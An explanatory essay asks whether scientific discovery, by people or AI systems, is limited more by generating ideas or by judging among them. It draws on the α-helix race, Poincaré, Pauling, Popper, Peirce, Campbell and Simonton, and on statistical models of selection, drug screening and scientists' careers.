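# Is scientific discovery limited by producing ideas or by choosing among them?

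## The question: many ideas or good choice among them

Discovery in science and mathematics, whether by people or more recently by machines, is often described as having two parts, producing ideas and discarding the bad ones. Computer scientists call this generate-and-test. The description leaves open which part limits the pace of discovery. Having more people or machines produce ideas speeds up science if ideas are scarce. But if good judgement is scarce, extra ideas only add to those waiting to be tested, and science speeds up when someone learns to choose better among them. Neither remedy works if scientists have described their problem in a way that excludes the answer.

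Long before computers existed, philosophers and scientists argued about whether discovery is limited by producing ideas or by choosing among them. AI has made the question practical, because a language model can write hundreds of hypotheses in an afternoon, while the experiments to test them may still take months.

### A case: the α-helix

Around 1950, two laboratories were competing to find out how the long chain of a protein coils. Lawrence Bragg, Max Perutz and John Kendrew worked on it in Cambridge, and the chemist Linus Pauling in California. Francis Crick watched the Cambridge attempt and recalled it in the lecture *The Impact of Linus Pauling on Molecular Biology*. Both groups built metal scale models with the known distances and angles between atoms, and looked for a shape that repeats regularly along the chain and is therefore a helix.

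Bragg's group built every helix that its assumptions allowed, and none looked right. Some were clumsy and some had holes in the middle. Two of the assumptions were wrong. A theoretical chemist had told the group that the peptide bond, which links one unit of the chain to the next, could twist, but it is more or less flat. The group had also inferred from a spot on an X-ray photograph that the helix must have a whole number of units per turn, a rule that holds inside crystals but not for a single helix. Pauling knew that the bond was flat, dropped the whole-number rule, and arrived at the α-helix, which has 3.6 units per turn. The series of structures he published also included one or two that did not turn out so well.

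Bragg's group does not seem to have lacked ideas. It had even built an α-helix without knowing it, but then twisted the model to force four units into each turn, which made it look awful. The group's visual judgment was also sound, since the models that looked wrong were wrong, but it wrote them up anyway.

### Generate-and-test, step by step

The process has five steps, and the terms that go with them recur throughout.

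1. Represent the problem. A *representation* is the way a researcher describes the problem, and it fixes the *search space*: the set of all candidates that a generator could produce under that description. Bragg's group described the protein as a helix with flexible joints and a whole number of units per turn, so the right answer lay outside its search space.
2. Produce candidates. A *candidate* is a hypothesis, proof idea, molecule, program or experiment that someone might pursue. The *generator* is whatever produces candidates: a person, a group, a program or a model. *Generation volume* is how many it produces, counting near-duplicates once, so that fifty rewordings of one hypothesis add one.
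3. Prune. *Pruning* means discarding candidates before they get a full test. *Pruning quality* is how well the judgement behind it tracks a candidate's true value.
4. Test. The *test* is the procedure that settles whether a candidate is right or good, such as a proof check, a laboratory experiment or the training run of an AI model. For a model of a molecule, the chemist calculates the X-ray pattern it would give and compares that with the photograph.
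5. Learn from the result. A failure can change what the generator produces next, what the judge discards, or the representation itself.

In 1964, Richard Feynman described scientific discovery in three steps: guess a law, compute its consequences, and compare them with nature. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from this description. It has no step for choosing which guess to pursue, and machines that run the whole cycle need one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis.

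How much pruning matters depends on how long the test takes. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, gives a result within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation on a new material takes hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether the material is stable. Making the material can take months.

Much of the cost of AI research is *experimental compute*, the computing power used to run AI experiments, as distinct from the AI's own thinking. A researcher's *compute multiplier* is how many times less experimental compute they need than a reference researcher to reach the same result, so someone with a multiplier of 4 needs a quarter as much. Part of the difference presumably comes from *research taste*, which is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and therefore includes more than pruning ideas.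 If AI systems acquire these skills, their contribution might speed up AI progress with human labour and physical compute held fixed, which is called *self-sustaining acceleration* here. Its prospects depend on whether research is limited by the number of ideas or by the judgement used to choose among them.

### Poincaré and Pauling on choosing

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré made the classic case for choice in his essay *L'Invention Mathématique* (1908). Anyone can combine known mathematical entities in new ways, he wrote, but the possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest. He described invention as "discernment, choice," by which he meant making the few useful combinations and not making the rest.

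Poincaré then doubted that "choice" was the right word, in a passage that the website Brain Pickings (now The Marginalian) reprinted in 2012. He noted that the word suggests a buyer looking through samples one by one, whereas a lifetime would be too short to examine every possible combination of ideas. Sterile combinations never come to the inventor's mind, he wrote. He compared the inventor to a second-round examiner, who questions only candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

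This rests on introspection, which is unreliable here. A mathematician who never becomes aware of the bad combinations cannot tell whether an unconscious process formed and rejected them or never formed them.

People who favour producing many ideas tend to quote Pauling's advice to have a lot of ideas and throw away the bad ones. O'Toole (2023), in *Pauling quote?*, traced the saying to a 1960 magazine article, which has only the part about having many ideas, and to a 1969 newspaper, which has all of it. In the newspaper, Pauling added, "Train your subconscious to discard the bad ones." This is close to the view of Poincaré, whom Pauling had cited with approval in a talk fourteen years earlier. Crick thought knowing which ideas to keep was harder than having them, and rather intuitive.

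Pauling's own attempt at the structure of DNA shows how scientists can fail to discard a bad idea. His model had three chains, held together by hydrogen atoms on the phosphate groups. Crick was so surprised that he checked Pauling's textbook, *General Chemistry*, which confirmed that those hydrogens would be there only in strong acid. A first-year chemistry check would have ruled the model out. But poor selection was only part of the problem, because Pauling was also working from old X-ray pictures that mixed up two forms of DNA. Crick was sure that Pauling would have found the answer quickly with better pictures.

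In the earlier talk, *The Genesis of Ideas*, Pauling (1955) even argued against making many guesses. For complicated crystals he used what he called the stochastic method. He guessed a plausible structure from its symmetry and from general chemical principles, calculated the X-ray intensities it would produce, and compared them with the measured ones. He wanted to allow the investigator only one guess, because with many, one would sooner or later match the limited data by luck, and the match would prove little. Suppose, for example, that a wrong structure has a 1 per cent chance of matching the data. If the investigator tries a hundred wrong structures, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. So extra guesses do harm, even when they take no effort to produce, unless the test becomes stricter as their number grows.

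### Popper and Peirce on testing and guessing

The philosopher Karl Popper put nearly all the emphasis on testing ideas. He held that there is no logical method for having new ones, and his theory of science concerns what happens to them afterwards. The psychologist Donald Campbell later generalised this view as "blind variation and selective retention". *Science* (Popper, 1962), the essay that gave the book *Conjectures and Refutations* its theme, contrasts two theories that excited Vienna in 1919. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. The psychologist Alfred Adler, when Popper described a case to him, immediately explained it in terms of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper concluded that confirmations are easy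 to find for nearly any theory, and that they count only when they result from a risky prediction. He thought that a theory is better the more it rules out, and that a genuine test is an attempt to refute it.

Popper's criterion rules out some theories before any experiment, namely those that forbid nothing. But it doesn't explain why any of the theories that are tested should survive.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician, had raised that difficulty decades earlier. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), he observed that disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives. In *Guessing* (1929), written around 1907, he reckoned that a being with no sense of what is plausible could think of a million million explanations for any phenomenon. At one test per second, working through half of them would take about 16,000 years. Since science has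 made progress in a few centuries, human guesses must be far better than chance. Peirce thought that few wrong guesses come before the right one, though he did not think the first is usually right. The test itself does not require this talent for guessing, he held, which matters only in selecting what to test.

Peirce had not always thought so. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) shows that in 1883 he had rejected the idea that valid reasoning about hypotheses depends on a special fit between the mind and the universe. He later gave two explanations of the gift: the human mind developed under the laws of nature and so tends to think along their lines, and people pick up clues without noticing them. His evidence for the second was an experiment he ran with the psychologist Joseph Jastrow. The experimenter changed the pressure on a subject's finger very slightly, and the subject had to say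 whether it had gone up or down, even when sure of feeling no difference. About three in five of these supposedly random answers (nearly a thousand, by Peirce's recollection) were correct. That is well beyond luck, but it is a long way from finding one true theory among a million million, and the experiment concerned sensation, where the clue was present at the fingertip.

The arithmetic also depends on a weak assumption, that scientists must test hypotheses one at a time. A single observation can rule out many at once, and if each test eliminated half of those remaining, forty tests would reduce a trillion hypotheses to about one. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so evenly, and designing ones that do takes skill. The argument doesn't establish that people have an instinct for guessing well, since much of the narrowing could come from what they already know, as Peirce himself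 allowed. It does support the more modest conclusion that a great deal of selection takes place before anyone runs a test.

Peirce also had a rule for deliberately choosing which hypothesis to test first. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he advised trying a hypothesis that takes two or three days to test before one that takes a month, even if the first seems a good deal less likely. If at most one of two hypotheses is true and the tests are reliable, starting with the one that has the higher probability per day of testing gives the shortest expected time to success. A three-day test should therefore come before a thirty-day test unless the second hypothesis is more than ten times as probable.

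### Three places where selection can happen

These writers disagree less than their slogans suggest, because they are describing selection at different stages. For Poincaré, the mind discards sterile combinations while it is generating ideas, before the thinker is aware of them. Peirce's rule about quick tests applies to hypotheses that have been stated but not yet tested. Popper's refutations occur when hypotheses are tested. Paavola draws part of this distinction within Peirce's theory, separating the formation of hypotheses from their preliminary evaluation, and places the guessing instinct mainly in their formation.

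Which steps count as pruning can entirely determine whether discovery depends on producing many ideas or on pruning them. Suppose a physicist faces Peirce's million million possible explanations, thinks of 20, considers 3 worth an experiment, and finds that 1 survives. All of these figures except Peirce's are invented. One can measure the narrowing at each step by how many times the number of possibilities halves.

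| Where selection happens | Possibilities before | Possibilities after | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the generator | 1,000,000,000,000 | 20 | 35.5 |
| Before the test | 20 | 3 | 2.7 |
| At the test | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |

The conclusion depends on what counts as pruning. Someone who calls all of this pruning will conclude that discovery is almost entirely a matter of choice. Someone who counts only the cut from 20 ideas to 3 in the physicist's notebook will see a modest judgement that a colleague might have made equally well, and will conclude that the physicist's real talent is having ideas. In what follows, pruning means only discarding candidates that a generator has produced. Selection inside the generator counts as a property of the generator, separate from the number of candidates, because a generator can produce better candidates without producing more.

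The distinction matters for the many AI systems in which a language model writes a batch of hypotheses and other programs criticise and rank them. Bisht and colleagues object that such ranking only reorders what the model has already produced. If training has made unusual hypotheses very rare in the model's output, a better critic will not make them more common.

### What would count as evidence

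An experimenter can find out which factor limits discovery by varying one factor at a time and measuring whether the number of correct or useful results per month or per dollar changes. To test volume, the experimenter requests ten times as many candidates from the same generator, with the same judge and number of tests. To test pruning, the experimenter keeps the same candidates and number of tests but changes the judge, using anything from a coin toss to the best available expert. To test the representation, the experimenter describes the problem differently and keeps the effort and the judge the same.

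One such comparison is not enough, because the factors interact. If a laboratory picks ten candidates at random to test, a pool of a thousand is no better than a pool of a hundred from the same source. The larger pool may be much better if a good judge picks the ten. If the laboratory can test every candidate, it doesn't need a judge to choose among them.

Historical cases rarely allow comparisons of this kind. Pauling differed from Bragg's group in both chemical knowledge and assumptions, and the race took place only once. Programs are easier to compare because an experimenter can run them again with one part changed. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment by Ríos-García and others on AI systems for science, in which the reasoning ability of the underlying language model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variance in success, and the surrounding software for tools, memory and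 criticism accounted for 1.5 per cent. This suggests that the model matters more than the software around it, at least across the range of software tested. It does not separate the effect of ideas from that of judgement, because a better model can both write better candidates and criticise them better. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to use one model to write candidates and another to judge them, then replace one model at a time.

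## What more candidates buy and what better selection buys

Calculation can answer part of this question. If we know how widely candidates differ in value, how accurate the judge is and how many tests the researcher can run, we can work out how much extra candidates would help and how much a better judge would. The calculations here start from simple assumptions, and the answer changes a good deal when the assumptions do.

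### Picking the best-looking candidate

Suppose a generator produces N candidates, a judge scores them all, and the researcher pursues only the one with the highest score. Suppose also that the candidates' true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). About one candidate in six is then more than one standard deviation better than the average, and about one in 740 is more than three standard deviations better.

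The correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the true values measures pruning quality. It is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Let m(N) be the value one should expect for the largest of N random draws from a bell curve. The winning score will then be, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the average score. But a high score is partly merit and partly luck. When scores and values are jointly normal, a candidate that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected true value of only ρ × s. Therefore:

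expected value of the top-scored candidate = ρ × m(N)

m(N) has no simple exact formula, but statisticians have computed it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values for 10 and 100 candidates, and *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives those for 10,000 and a million. For 1,000, one can use the approximation (0.2069 × ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

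| Candidates | Perfect judge (ρ = 1) | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.46 |

When a weak judge (ρ = 0.3) chooses from 10,000 candidates instead of 100, the expected value of the pick rises from 0.75 to 1.16. A somewhat better judge, with ρ of about 0.46, would achieve the same with the original 100, because 0.46 × 2.51 ≈ 0.3 × 3.85. Even with a million candidates, the weak judge would do worse on average than a perfect judge choosing from ten.

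This is because ρ multiplies the result, while each tenfold increase in N adds less than the one before. Near N = 100, raising ρ by 1 per cent improves the result about as much as adding 7 per cent more candidates. Adding candidates also helps more when ρ is higher. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates adds 0.40 when ρ is 0.3 and twice as much when ρ is 0.6.

If a generator's candidates have average value μ and standard deviation σ, the chosen one has expected value μ + σ × ρ × m(N). So a generator can also improve by producing ideas that are better on average or that vary more in quality. Doubling σ helps as much as doubling ρ, since bad ideas do no harm if the judge discards them.

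### An experiment with product ideas

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, built a theory of group creativity on the number of ideas, their mean quality, the variance in their quality, and the group's ability to discern the best ones. Earlier research on brainstorming had mostly counted ideas or averaged their quality. The three researchers argued that a company looking for a new product would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 decent ones.

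In the experiment, 44 students from a product design course worked in groups of four to invent sports products or dormitory products for students. In the team version, the members worked together for half an hour. In the hybrid version, they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Every student took part in both versions. Each group then chose and ranked its five best ideas. Separate panels rated all 443 ideas on ten-point scales, one panel judging business value and the other judging how likely its members were to buy the product.

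| | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average business value, all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average business value, best five ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average business value, five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

Hybrid groups had more than twice as many ideas as teams. Their ideas were slightly better on average, and their best ideas were clearly better. But the ideas they chose were no better than their average idea, and not significantly different from the ones the teams chose. The hybrid groups kept some advantage in the panel's ratings of how likely they were to buy, but it shrank from 0.90 points among the best five ideas to 0.32 among the chosen five. The correlation between a group's own ranking and the panels' ratings was below 0.2 in every comparison.

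The formula predicts this result when ρ is small, though the experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The same ratings determined both the best five ideas and their average of 6.03, so some of those ideas made the top five because of lucky ratings. The groups also had only five minutes to judge ideas they had just invented, and outsiders might have judged them better. Nobody made or sold the products, so the "true" values are averages of many opinions.

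### When true candidates are rare

Often a candidate is a hypothesis that is either true or false, rather than more or less valuable, and most are false. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is true, and that a filter passes 80 per cent of the true ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it passes 80 of the 100 true ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 false ones. Under 2 per cent of those that pass are true, so the laboratory has to run about 63 tests for each success.

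With ten times as many candidates, 800 true ones and 49,950 false ones pass the filter. The laboratory can find ten times as many truths if it can run ten times as many tests, but the share of true candidates among them stays the same. If the laboratory instead improves the filter so that it passes only 0.5 per cent of the false candidates, about 500 false ones remain beside the 80 true ones. The share of true ones rises to about 14 per cent, and the number of tests per success falls to about 7.

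In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after filtering = odds before × (share of true candidates passed ÷ share of false candidates passed)

Here the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is true, initially 1 to 999, by 16, and the improved filter multiplies them by 160. Passing all the true candidates instead of 80 per cent would only raise the multiplier from 16 to 20, so nearly all the possible improvement comes from rejecting more false ones. With the original filter, a generator that is right ten times as often, producing 1 true candidate in 100, would raise the share of true candidates among those that pass by about as much as the improved filter does.

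In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) asked why making and testing more compounds had not made drug discovery more productive. Through the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. The cost of screening a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

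In Scannell and Bosley's model, each molecule has a score on a screening test, for instance in cells or mice, and a true value in patients. The two are jointly normal, and their correlation is the test's *predictive validity*. The company advances molecules that score above a threshold, and Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of these would succeed. A company that accepts only the top thousandth has to screen a thousand molecules for each one it accepts. A company with more molecules can therefore be choosier, which makes the comparison fairer to high throughput than one with fixed pass rates.

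In searches where 1 molecule in 100 or 1 in 100,000 would succeed, raising the correlation by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5, say) improved the share of successes more than a tenfold increase in throughput did over much of the range. Extra throughput hardly helped when the correlation was very low, but it helped greatly when the correlation was high and successes were very rare.

They also tried chains of screens, each passing the top tenth of molecules. A single screen with a correlation of 0.9 required 14 molecules for each success found, while two screens at 0.7 required 33 and three at 0.6 required 70. Adding a screen could lower the share of good molecules if it agreed closely with the previous screen but poorly with results in patients. Agreement between two screens is therefore weak evidence that either is accurate.

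Scannell and Bosley suggest that once a good screening model has led to effective treatments for a disease, research moves on to diseases whose models are worse, so average validity falls. Their calculation shows that quite a small fall would be enough to cancel huge gains in throughput, but not that the fall happened. They concede that estimates of validity are educated guesses at best, because nobody can test large numbers of untried molecules in patients to check them. This difficulty may also be why companies neglected validity, since throughput is easy to measure and report to a manager.

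### When a cheap test settles the matter

Now suppose that the test is exact and so cheap that the researcher can apply it to every candidate. Checking a proposed factor of a large number is like this. No judge is needed, and if each candidate has an independent probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate has a probability p of success, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success takes about 3/p candidates. When p is 1 in 1,000, a thousand candidates give a 63 per cent chance and three thousand give 95 per cent, so producing more candidates works very well. When p is 1 in a million, a thousand candidates give a 0.1 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent takes about three million. With Peirce's million million equally likely explanations, it would take about three million million random guesses.

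So more attempts can replace judgement here, but only if the generator already has a workable chance of producing the right answer. If p is zero, as it was for Bragg's group while they insisted on a whole number of units per turn, no number of attempts is enough. The same formula explains why success can stall after an encouraging start. Suppose p is 1 in 100 for half of a set of problems and 1 in 10 million for the rest. A thousand attempts at each problem would solve practically all of the easy half, but even a hundred thousand at each would solve only about 1 per cent of the hard half.

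Most research lies between these extremes, with reliable tests that cost something and candidates that differ in their chances of success. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this situation as prioritized search. A researcher has a huge but fixed set of possible designs, such as molecules built from a list of components. A predictive model, which could be a theory, a hunch or an AI system, gives each design a probability q of success. Every test costs the same amount c, a success is worth 1, and the test never passes a bad design. The best strategy is to test the designs in descending order of q and stop at the first success or when q falls below c.

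The chance of finding something is then 1 minus the product of the chances of failure, (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃) and so on, down to the last design worth testing. This is the exact-test formula with a different p for each candidate.

Suppose a test costs 2.5 per cent of the value of a success, and the researcher stops at the first success. If the four best designs have probabilities of success of 10, 8, 5 and 3 per cent, and all others are below 2.5 per cent, the researcher should test up to four. This gives a 24 per cent chance of success and takes 3.5 tests on average. If a better predictor gives the top two designs 30 and 10 per cent, and all others less than 2.5 per cent, the researcher should test at most two. The chance of success rises to 37 per cent and the average number of tests falls to 1.7. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, for a given maximum number of tests, better prediction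 brings more success with fewer tests on average whenever it raises the cumulative chance of success at every point down the ranking. If the researcher can also change the maximum, the number of designs worth testing may rise or fall.

Two of their extensions matter for choosing research projects. In the first, designs differ in payoff. If two have the same expected value, the researcher should first test the one with the lower probability and higher payoff, since a success there is more likely to end the search. In the second, tests are slow, so researchers have reason to run many at once. This saves time but means paying for all of them even if the first would have succeeded. Better prediction is most useful when tests are fast enough to run one after another. The three economists conclude that AI's gains in prediction may have little effect without investment in testing.

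The model assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate, which is generous. If the predictor were confidently wrong, the researcher would start with the wrong designs, and nothing in the ranking would reveal the error.

In a later work, a chapter in *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe scientific productivity as the product of four terms, for generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. Doubling any term doubles the product, however low the others are, so strictly speaking none of them is a bottleneck, although they write that any of them can be. But the term for designs is the chance that a given test succeeds, which cannot exceed 1. If 1 test in 50 succeeds now, better selection of designs can multiply the number of successes by at most 50. After that, only more tests will help.

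### More tests, and cheaper candidates

Under the formula ρ × m(N), producing more candidates adds little, partly because the researcher can pick only one. Suppose instead that the laboratory can test ten candidates, learn their true values exactly, and keep the best.

| How the laboratory picks ten candidates to test | Expected value of the best (approximate) |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 |
| Top ten of 100, ρ = 0.3 | 2.0 |
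| Top ten of 100, ρ = 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Top ten of 10,000, ρ = 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Top ten of 100, perfect judge | 2.5 |

With a single pick, a hundredfold increase in candidates was worth the same as raising ρ from 0.3 to 0.46. With ten tests, the same increase is worth much more, about as much as a perfect judge. The judge only has to place a very good candidate in the top ten, and the tests can then identify it. Even a poor judge can do that if the pool is large enough. So a laboratory that can run a moderate number of tests has more reason to increase the number of candidates than one that can pursue only a single project.

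Even with diminishing returns, extra candidates can be worth producing if they cost almost nothing. If a program can write and score a candidate for one cent, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 costs $99, which is trivial compared with a $100,000 experiment. If an expert has to spend an hour judging each candidate, the same increase takes about five years of full-time work, and finding a better judge starts to look attractive.

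### Heavy tails and near-duplicates

The bell curve has thin tails, so extreme values are very rare. In some fields a few ideas may be worth thousands of times as much as a typical one, which would make the case for producing many ideas much stronger. An appendix by Girotra and colleagues shows the effect of the distribution's shape, using a family of distributions with a shape parameter ξ. The distribution of the best of N ideas is shifted upwards by (N^ξ − 1)/ξ, in units of the original scale. When ξ is −0.5, quality has a ceiling, and going from 100 ideas to 10,000 raises the shift only from 1.8 to 1.98. As ξ approaches 0, the same increase doubles the shift from 4.6 to 9.2. When ξ is 0.5, the shift rises from 18 to 198.

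Economists have built theories of growth on this difference. As Agrawal and colleagues recount, Kortum showed in 1997 that draws from a heavy-tailed distribution can sustain exponential technical progress if the number of draws grows suitably. In 2021 Jones obtained exponential growth even with thin tails, because the number of possible combinations of ideas grows so fast. But Jones's result requires someone to evaluate all the combinations, which is infeasible when each test takes a lot of time or money.

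Near-duplicates weaken the case for volume. Given fifty ideas in twenty wordings each, even a perfect judge can expect to pick one only 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for a thousand distinct ideas. Partial similarity also lowers the expected maximum, to about 71 per cent of m(N) if a shared approach gives the candidates' values a correlation of 0.5 with one another. A million such candidates would give 3.4, hardly more than a thousand independent ones. Girotra and colleagues expected this to hurt teams, because ideas with similar content tend to have similar quality. Consecutive ideas did resemble each other more in teams, and building on the previous idea did not make ideas better.

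Duplicates can also mislead an imperfect judge. If the judge errs independently on each wording, the idea with the most wordings has the most chances to score too high by luck.

### Judges that fail under hard selection

In the formula, increasing the number of candidates, N, never makes the result worse. This assumes that the judge's errors have no heavier tails than the candidates' true values. If they do, a very high score is more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent candidate, and selecting from more candidates can make the result worse. This over-optimization of an imperfect judge is one form of what economists call Goodhart's law.

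Suppose a judge is perfect except that one candidate in 1,000, whatever its real merit, has some feature that makes the judge give it an enormous score. If the pool contains no such candidate, the researcher gets the true best of N. Otherwise, the researcher gets one of those candidates, and its expected value is just the average, 0.

| Candidates | Chance that none fools the judge | Expected value of the pick |
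|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0.00 |

Having more candidates helps up to about a hundred. Beyond that, adding candidates mostly turns up ones the judge overrates, and with 10,000, picking at random would work as well as using the judge's top choice. Testing the top ten instead of only the first doesn't solve the problem, because the judge will badly overrate about ten of the 10,000, and those will take up most or all of the ten tests.

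An ordinary trial of the judge would probably miss the weakness. If someone checked its scores against the truth for fifty candidates, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none was of the deceptive kind, in which case the judge would look perfect. A correlation measured on ordinary candidates is weak evidence about the extreme scores that a large search will select. The problem gets worse if the generator learns from the judge's scores, because it will then produce more of whatever the judge overrates.

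Pauling's objection to making many guesses was similar, except that he worried about the test itself. In the opposite case, where true values have heavy tails and the judge's errors do not, the highest scores are the most trustworthy, because only an exceptional candidate could have received them.

A second judge can help, but only if its weaknesses differ from the first judge's. If each judge mistakenly gives a high score to one candidate in 1,000, independently of the other, and the researcher ranks candidates by the lower of the two scores, only about one in a million will rank highly by mistake.

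## Producing many ideas: scientists, groups and language models

The selection formulas take the supply of ideas as given. Whether a bigger supply brings more discoveries in practice depends on how many of the extra ideas are new and whether quality falls as people produce more.

### Campbell's case for blind variation

Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, collects several nineteenth-century versions of the argument that discovery depends on producing many ideas. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain stressed how many trials lay behind inventions such as glass and gunpowder. The economist W. Stanley Jevons thought that great discoverers probably make more wrong guesses than lesser minds do, and leave a record of no more than a hundredth of them. William James wrote that good and bad ideas are "on an exact equality in respect of their origin", which would imply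 that people can have more good ideas only by having more ideas overall.

In 1960 Campbell turned this into his general theory of blind variation and selective retention. The process requires a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. Campbell held that every genuine increase in knowledge comes about this way, including those that come from thinking, where people try out ideas in their heads. His core argument is that knowledge of the answer logically cannot guide the search for it, because someone who already knew which idea would work would have no problem left to solve.

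A search is blind if the order in which it tries options has nothing to do with where the answer lies. It need not be random, since going through every square of a grid in order is also blind. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, the theory's main advocate since the 1980s, long treated "blind" and "random" as equivalent and called the theory Darwinian. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, withdraws both claims and notes that Campbell's paper does not cite Darwin.

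Simonton now describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the person thinks of the idea straight away. The second, u, is how useful it turns out to be, and the third, v, is how far the person knew that beforehand. Then:

- blindness = 1 − v
- sightedness = p × u × v
- creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

When a mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula, p, u and v all equal 1, so the idea has perfect sightedness and no creativity. When James Watson was fitting together the bases of DNA, he knew that one of four pairings had to work, so v was about 0.25 for each. An idea with p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5 scores 0.25 for both sightedness and creativity. Simonton (2013) had already used these three quantities in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* to argue that creativity is inversely related to sightedness.

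### Objections to blindness

The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that knowledge and purpose guide creative people's ideas, and compared belief in the theory of blind variation and selective retention to a conventional religious faith. Gabora's *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2011) develops this objection in more detail. Because of how human memory is organized, thinking of one thing can bring to mind another with shared features, even if nobody has connected the two before. A creative person therefore doesn't need many chance combinations, and can think of a few that already suit the problem better than chance would allow. If ideas are guided this much, the guidance explains most of the success and selection explains little.

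Gabora also argues that a thinker does not really select among ideas, because each attempt changes the standard for the next. The example in dispute is Picasso's *Guernica*, for which 45 numbered and dated sketches survive. Simonton had asked people to arrange the figures from these sketches in order of progress towards the finished painting. Their order showed that Picasso had not advanced steadily, and Simonton took the false starts as a sign of blindness. Gabora replies that a switch from one part of the painting to another can look like a step backwards. A discarded sketch, such as the one in which a mother carries her dead child up a ladder, may also have taught Picasso something that changed his idea of the whole painting.

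Simonton replies that sightedness comes in degrees and that the theory never denied expertise. Chemists explaining a reaction don't consider phlogiston (a substance that early chemists thought burning released), because their knowledge keeps such ideas from coming up. Their search becomes blind where their expertise runs out. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, adds that informed guesses themselves rest on earlier trial and error, which people remember and reuse.

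These replies protect the theory but weaken it as an argument for producing many ideas. If the knowledge behind a good guess came from other people's failures long ago, the scientist who uses it today may need very few guesses. And creative ideas are blind by definition, because the definition of creativity includes the factor 1 − v. Simonton admits that this looks like a tautology, but says the theory could be refuted by showing that highly creative people usually get their best ideas on the first try. Testing this would require a large, representative sample of well-documented cases, which nobody seems to have assembled.

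The theory also covers searches of very different sizes. Watson needed at most four trials, while Peirce's imaginary being needed about half a trillion. Campbell's argument applies to both, since both search blind to some extent, so only evidence about scientists' actual output can show which of them a working scientist resembles.

### Hits and misses over a scientific career

Simonton proposed such evidence in 1985, in what he later called the *equal-odds rule*. It holds that a scientist's number of successful works is proportional to the total number of works:

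hits = r × works

Under this rule, the ratio r does not depend on how much a scientist produces, so prolific scientists have the same success rate as less prolific ones. If 1 paper in 20 is a hit, someone who writes 40 papers should expect two hits and someone who writes 200 should expect ten.

Several researchers have since challenged the rule. Simonton still expects more output to bring more hits, but he now finds it much less clear that the ratio of hits to output should stay constant. He also warns that the rule doesn't test Campbell's theory. Campbell was writing about trials in thought, whereas a published paper contains many ideas that have already survived the author's own selection. A paper is therefore closer to a completed test than to an untested idea. Even if the rule held exactly, it would show that scientists who finish more projects have more successes, and finishing projects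 takes time and money as well as ideas.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, counting the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in their sequence of papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn published his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had made him retire. Most physicists published their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers. But the timing looked the same when the researchers randomly shuffled the citations among each physicist's papers, so changes in the number of papers published over the years explain it.

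If experience made scientists much better at choosing successful projects, their best papers would tend to come late in the sequence of their publications. Instead, each paper seems to have about the same chance of being a big success, so writing more papers improves the chance of having one.

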